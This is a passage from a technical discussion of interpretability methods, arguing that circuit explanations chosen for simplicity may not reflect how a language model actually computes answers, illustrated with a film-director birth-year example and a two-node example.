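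How strictly the simplified model must match the original matters even more. The exact form of their simplification procedure preserves what each original component does. The approximate form, which they propose for practical use, only requires the whole model's output to stay close to the original's, so a simpler model could pass even if it computed its answers differently.

The film example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can name the director of each of 1,000 films and the birth year of each of the 100 directors who made them. These 1,100 facts are enough to work out the director's birth year for every film. A direct list of films and years would add 1,000 redundant entries, so the shortest description of the model's behaviour would leave it out. Yet Khandelwal and Pavlick's results suggest that Llama 3 3B answers most of these questions directly, even though it knows both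 facts.

An explanation chosen only for its simplicity is a convenient description of what a model does, but the model's real parts may be more numerous and more redundant. Simplicity is still a sensible reason to test one explanation before another, and the planted circuits show that methods that look for small sets of components can find real ones. But the chosen explanation must also predict the effects of changes to the model that weren't used to find it. In the two-node example, the simplest circuits fail this test when someone changes the node they leave out.
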